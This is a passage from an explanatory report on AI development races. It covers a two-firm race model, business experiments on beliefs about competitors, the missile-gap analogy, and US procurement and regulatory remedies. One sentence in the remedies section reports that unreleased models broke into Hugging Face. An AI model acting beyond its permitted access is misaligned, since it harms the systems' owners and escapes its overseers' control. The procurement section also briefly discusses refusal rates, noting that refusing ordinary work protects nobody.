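Imitation could also spread caution. If Amodei is right that losing recruits makes rivals more interested in safety practices, one developer's public delay might make it easier for a nervous executive at another company to propose one. A researcher could check whether developers lengthen their tests after a respected rival does, when no incident or new rule explains the change. So far there have been too few voluntary delays to tell.

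### Would better information calm the race?

In the race model, Heron's safety level depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. The table shows what happens when Heron misjudges its lead but Marlin knows the true lead. Enmity is 0.5, as before.

| Real lead | Lead Heron believes it has | Heron's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Chance if Heron knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
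| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Heron | 60% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Marlin | About 40% | 60% |

Telling Heron the truth about Marlin makes everyone much safer if Heron has overestimated Marlin, but it makes things worse if Heron has underestimated Marlin, because Heron then cuts its own precautions to stay ahead.

The EU-wide experiment with firms by Baumann and colleagues fits this pattern. Most firms had underestimated their competitors, so on average the correct figures raised planned AI investment. But firms that had overestimated their domestic competitors planned to invest less after learning the truth. Firms gave the new figures about a third of the weight and their earlier beliefs the rest. Both Baumann and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments could use such information to speed up adoption, whereas someone worried about racing would want to slow it down.

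It isn't obvious whether developers underestimate or overestimate their rivals. A developer that judges a rival by its public products will probably underestimate it, because the strongest unreleased models are reportedly far ahead of released ones. One that plans for the worst will overestimate it. News about competitors can also affect prices as well as speed. In Menkhoff's German experiment, firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption.

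### Why the foreign result is awkward

In the European experiment, firms responded to domestic competitors but not detectably to foreign ones, although developers and governments often justify speed by pointing to foreign rivals. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the foreign effect of about −0.53 to 0.09, so a large positive effect is unlikely. Firms in all twelve countries believed that firms in Germany, France and Italy were investing more than firms at home, so the lack of a detectable response cannot be explained by a belief that foreign rivals were behind. Six of the twelve countries were actually ahead of the average for those three.

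If frontier developers behave the same way, OpenAI hurries mainly because of Anthropic and Google, and talk of China is more of a justification than a cause. That would help a government that wanted to slow the race, since it could regulate all the rivals that mattered most.

But the experiment's setting is very different from frontier AI development. A builder in Portugal has few German competitors, while frontier developers sell the same product all over the world. German firms also aren't a military threat to Portugal. And the experiment was about how firms that *use* AI divide their investment budgets, not how long developers test a new model. The result is a reason to ask for evidence when a developer says that a foreign rival forces its pace, but it can't show that the developer is wrong.

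Governments may respond to foreign rivals even if companies don't, and they can pass the pressure on to those companies. In one well-documented case, a government badly misjudged a foreign rival.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American politicians and experts believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what happened. In late 1957, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence expected 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960. The United States had at least as many ICBMs as the Soviets throughout the supposed gap.

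Several mistakes contributed. Analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and politicians compared that number with how many the United States planned to build. The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates, and so did John F. Kennedy, who was running for president against the party in office. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also exaggerated, boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. He told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

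In September 1961, new intelligence led the United States to sharply lower its estimate of Soviet ICBMs. Belfield and Ruhl, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), quote the former presidential adviser Daniel Ellsberg, who said the estimate found "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. However, the estimate itself, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the figure at about 50, partly because he thought the Soviets' aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. The United States was ahead on the main estimate but slightly behind on his.

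A rival AI developer that talks confidently and hires quickly may have a much better model, or it may want investors to think so. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. Bluffing is harder when anyone can test the model, so the danger is greatest with unreleased models.

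A mistaken belief of this kind could affect how Anthropic applies its safety policy. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model when no competitor is close, so if it overestimated a competitor, it could conclude that the promise didn't apply. OpenAI's clause about relaxing its requirements is less vulnerable to this error because it depends on another developer actually releasing a high-risk system.

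### What the missile gap doesn't prove

Correcting the numbers did not end the American build-up. Six years later, in *Mutual Deterrence*, Defense Secretary McNamara (1967) said the country had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman missile alone. He argued that security meant preparing for "a worst plausible case", and that it was "in a sense" irrelevant whether the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. A developer with the same attitude would gain little from an accurate report about its rivals.

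Some of that build-up may have been a reasonable response to what the Soviets were expected to do next. The 1961 estimate was that they would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 and that their leaders wanted several hundred. The forecasts may also have mattered less than the politics around them. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* says that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it", though the agency had an interest in saying so. War on the Rocks describes Cold War studies that examined whether each side was reacting to the other at all. If AI developers would build stronger models at the same pace without competitors, neither imitation nor misjudgement explains much of that pace.

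Belfield and Ruhl's other example is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Germany had decided against an all-out effort. Belfield and Ruhl still think the scientists were "surely right" to go ahead, given how little they knew. Acting on a belief that turns out to be false can be reasonable when the alternative is a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Belfield and Ruhl also say that not all such sprints are mistaken.

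Reassurance can be mistaken too. In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl argued that American experts didn't need to panic about China because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. Less than three years later, DeepSeek released a model about as good as the leading American ones. The missile gap is a good reason to ask who produced an estimate and whether it describes what is possible or what is likely, but it doesn't show whether today's estimates are too high.

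### Do hurried public buyers reward early release?

Agencies and developers also affect each other directly, because agencies buy developers' products. The clearest example of an agency buying in a hurry is the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In its January 2026 strategy, the department calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and tells staff to accept "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. It wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion".

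Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this target with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud. Some of that time presumably went on engineering that did not improve safety. But the DoD strategy also lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

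The 30-day rule rewards fast delivery after release, which leaves the department less time for its own tests. It doesn't directly reward early release. If Heron releases a model in March and Marlin spends two more months testing and releases in May, both can meet the deadline. The pressure to release early comes from the demand for the newest model, since Heron has no competitor in April. No developer is known to have moved a launch date to please the department.

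Buyers can also ask developers to make the model itself less cautious. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon's strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". These demands aren't necessarily reckless, because refusing to help plan a supply route protects nobody. But they give a developer that wants the contract a reason to loosen restrictions, including useful ones.

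Starting the 30-day deadline when a model passes an agreed safety test would be a small change, but it could lead developers to compete to pass the test sooner.

### How much influence do public buyers have?

What agency behaviour implies for developers depends partly on how much of their revenue comes from government, and reliable figures for this are hard to find. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary office use accounts for a small part of their revenue. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* says that the licence it now gives American governments for free normally costs $15 per user per month. If all 3.4 million people with access to AI through the federal OneGov deals paid that price to one company, it would receive $612 million a year. That would be less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of about $67 billion. The calculation leaves out usage charges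 and separate military contracts, but even if they made the total ten times larger, it would be about 9% of that revenue.

A developer would probably not delay a worldwide release to complete a government's tests, because it could sell to private customers at once and finish the tests later. However, OpenAI now extends its free licence and half-price usage to state, local and tribal governments, so it evidently values public customers for more than their current payments. It may want future sales, a good reputation or friendly regulators, and public buyers could ask for better testing in return.

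The US government seems to have much more influence over developers through its other powers than as a customer. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* describes Anthropic's legal fight against its designation as a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic was seeking quick relief, so it had reason to stress the size of the loss. But other companies were worried too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, a design company that sells agencies products with AI features built on Claude, warned investors that a ban could hurt its government sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warns of lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation from government actions.

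A government can use this power to demand caution or to punish it. Developers will respond to whichever they expect.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Which developers it covers | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | Those that want public contracts | Buyers willing to wait for a tested model |
| Shared testing | Those that volunteer, or that a law requires to take part | Testers who are competent and treat rivals alike |
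| Verified agreements | Those that sign | A way for each developer to check the others |
| Binding rules | All those within the government's reach | A regulator that can measure precautions |

Purchasing conditions are the easiest to introduce, because an agency can put them in its next contract, but they are also the weakest. Most apply only to the product on sale, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A contract would have to cover how the developer trains and uses its internal models, and a customer that provides 1% of the developer's revenue may not get such terms.

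Shared testing could reduce the advantage of skipping tests if every developer had to wait the same time for the same tests. In June 2026, Axios reported that an executive order then under discussion could require developers to share new models with the government before release. The testers would need some independence from the buyers, because a government that wants the newest model in 30 days isn't impartial about whether it is ready. The testers would also learn how close rival developers were to each other, and sharing that information would be dangerous in a close race.

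Agreements can work between parties who don't trust each other. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 argument that nuclear rivals could use both binding treaties and informal cooperation to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. Developers share a similar interest in avoiding a disaster, but it is harder to check whether they are keeping an agreement. The Soviet missile sites that analysts identified in 1961 were huge, had their own railway lines and took about two years to build. A data centre is also hard to hide, but from outside it may look much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

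Government orders can make developers hesitate. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that after the Trump administration's clash with Anthropic, OpenAI might think twice before releasing its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions. He criticised such reactive regulation, saying it has a "chilling effect" on research. Developers could plan for a rule they knew in advance, and such a rule would be less likely to favour whichever company got on better with the president.

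In the race model, a legal minimum for safety can let the leading company be safer than the law requires and still win. Suppose Heron again leads by 0.2, and the law sets a minimum of 0.6 for both companies. Marlin can't go below 0.6, so Heron can raise its safety to almost 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. In reality, no regulator can measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and developers might do well on whatever the regulator measured while neglecting other aspects of safety.

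The result also changes if a foreign developer is outside the law. Suppose that developer is as close behind Heron as Marlin is. Even if Heron drops to the legal minimum of 0.6, the foreign developer can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60% again, and the law has only changed who wins. If the foreign developer is 0.4 behind, Heron can keep its safety level at almost 0.8 and still win, though it would need a larger lead if there were more enmity between the two. A government considering such a law therefore needs to know roughly how far behind foreign developers probably are, and it should get that estimate from people who would not benefit from an alarming one.
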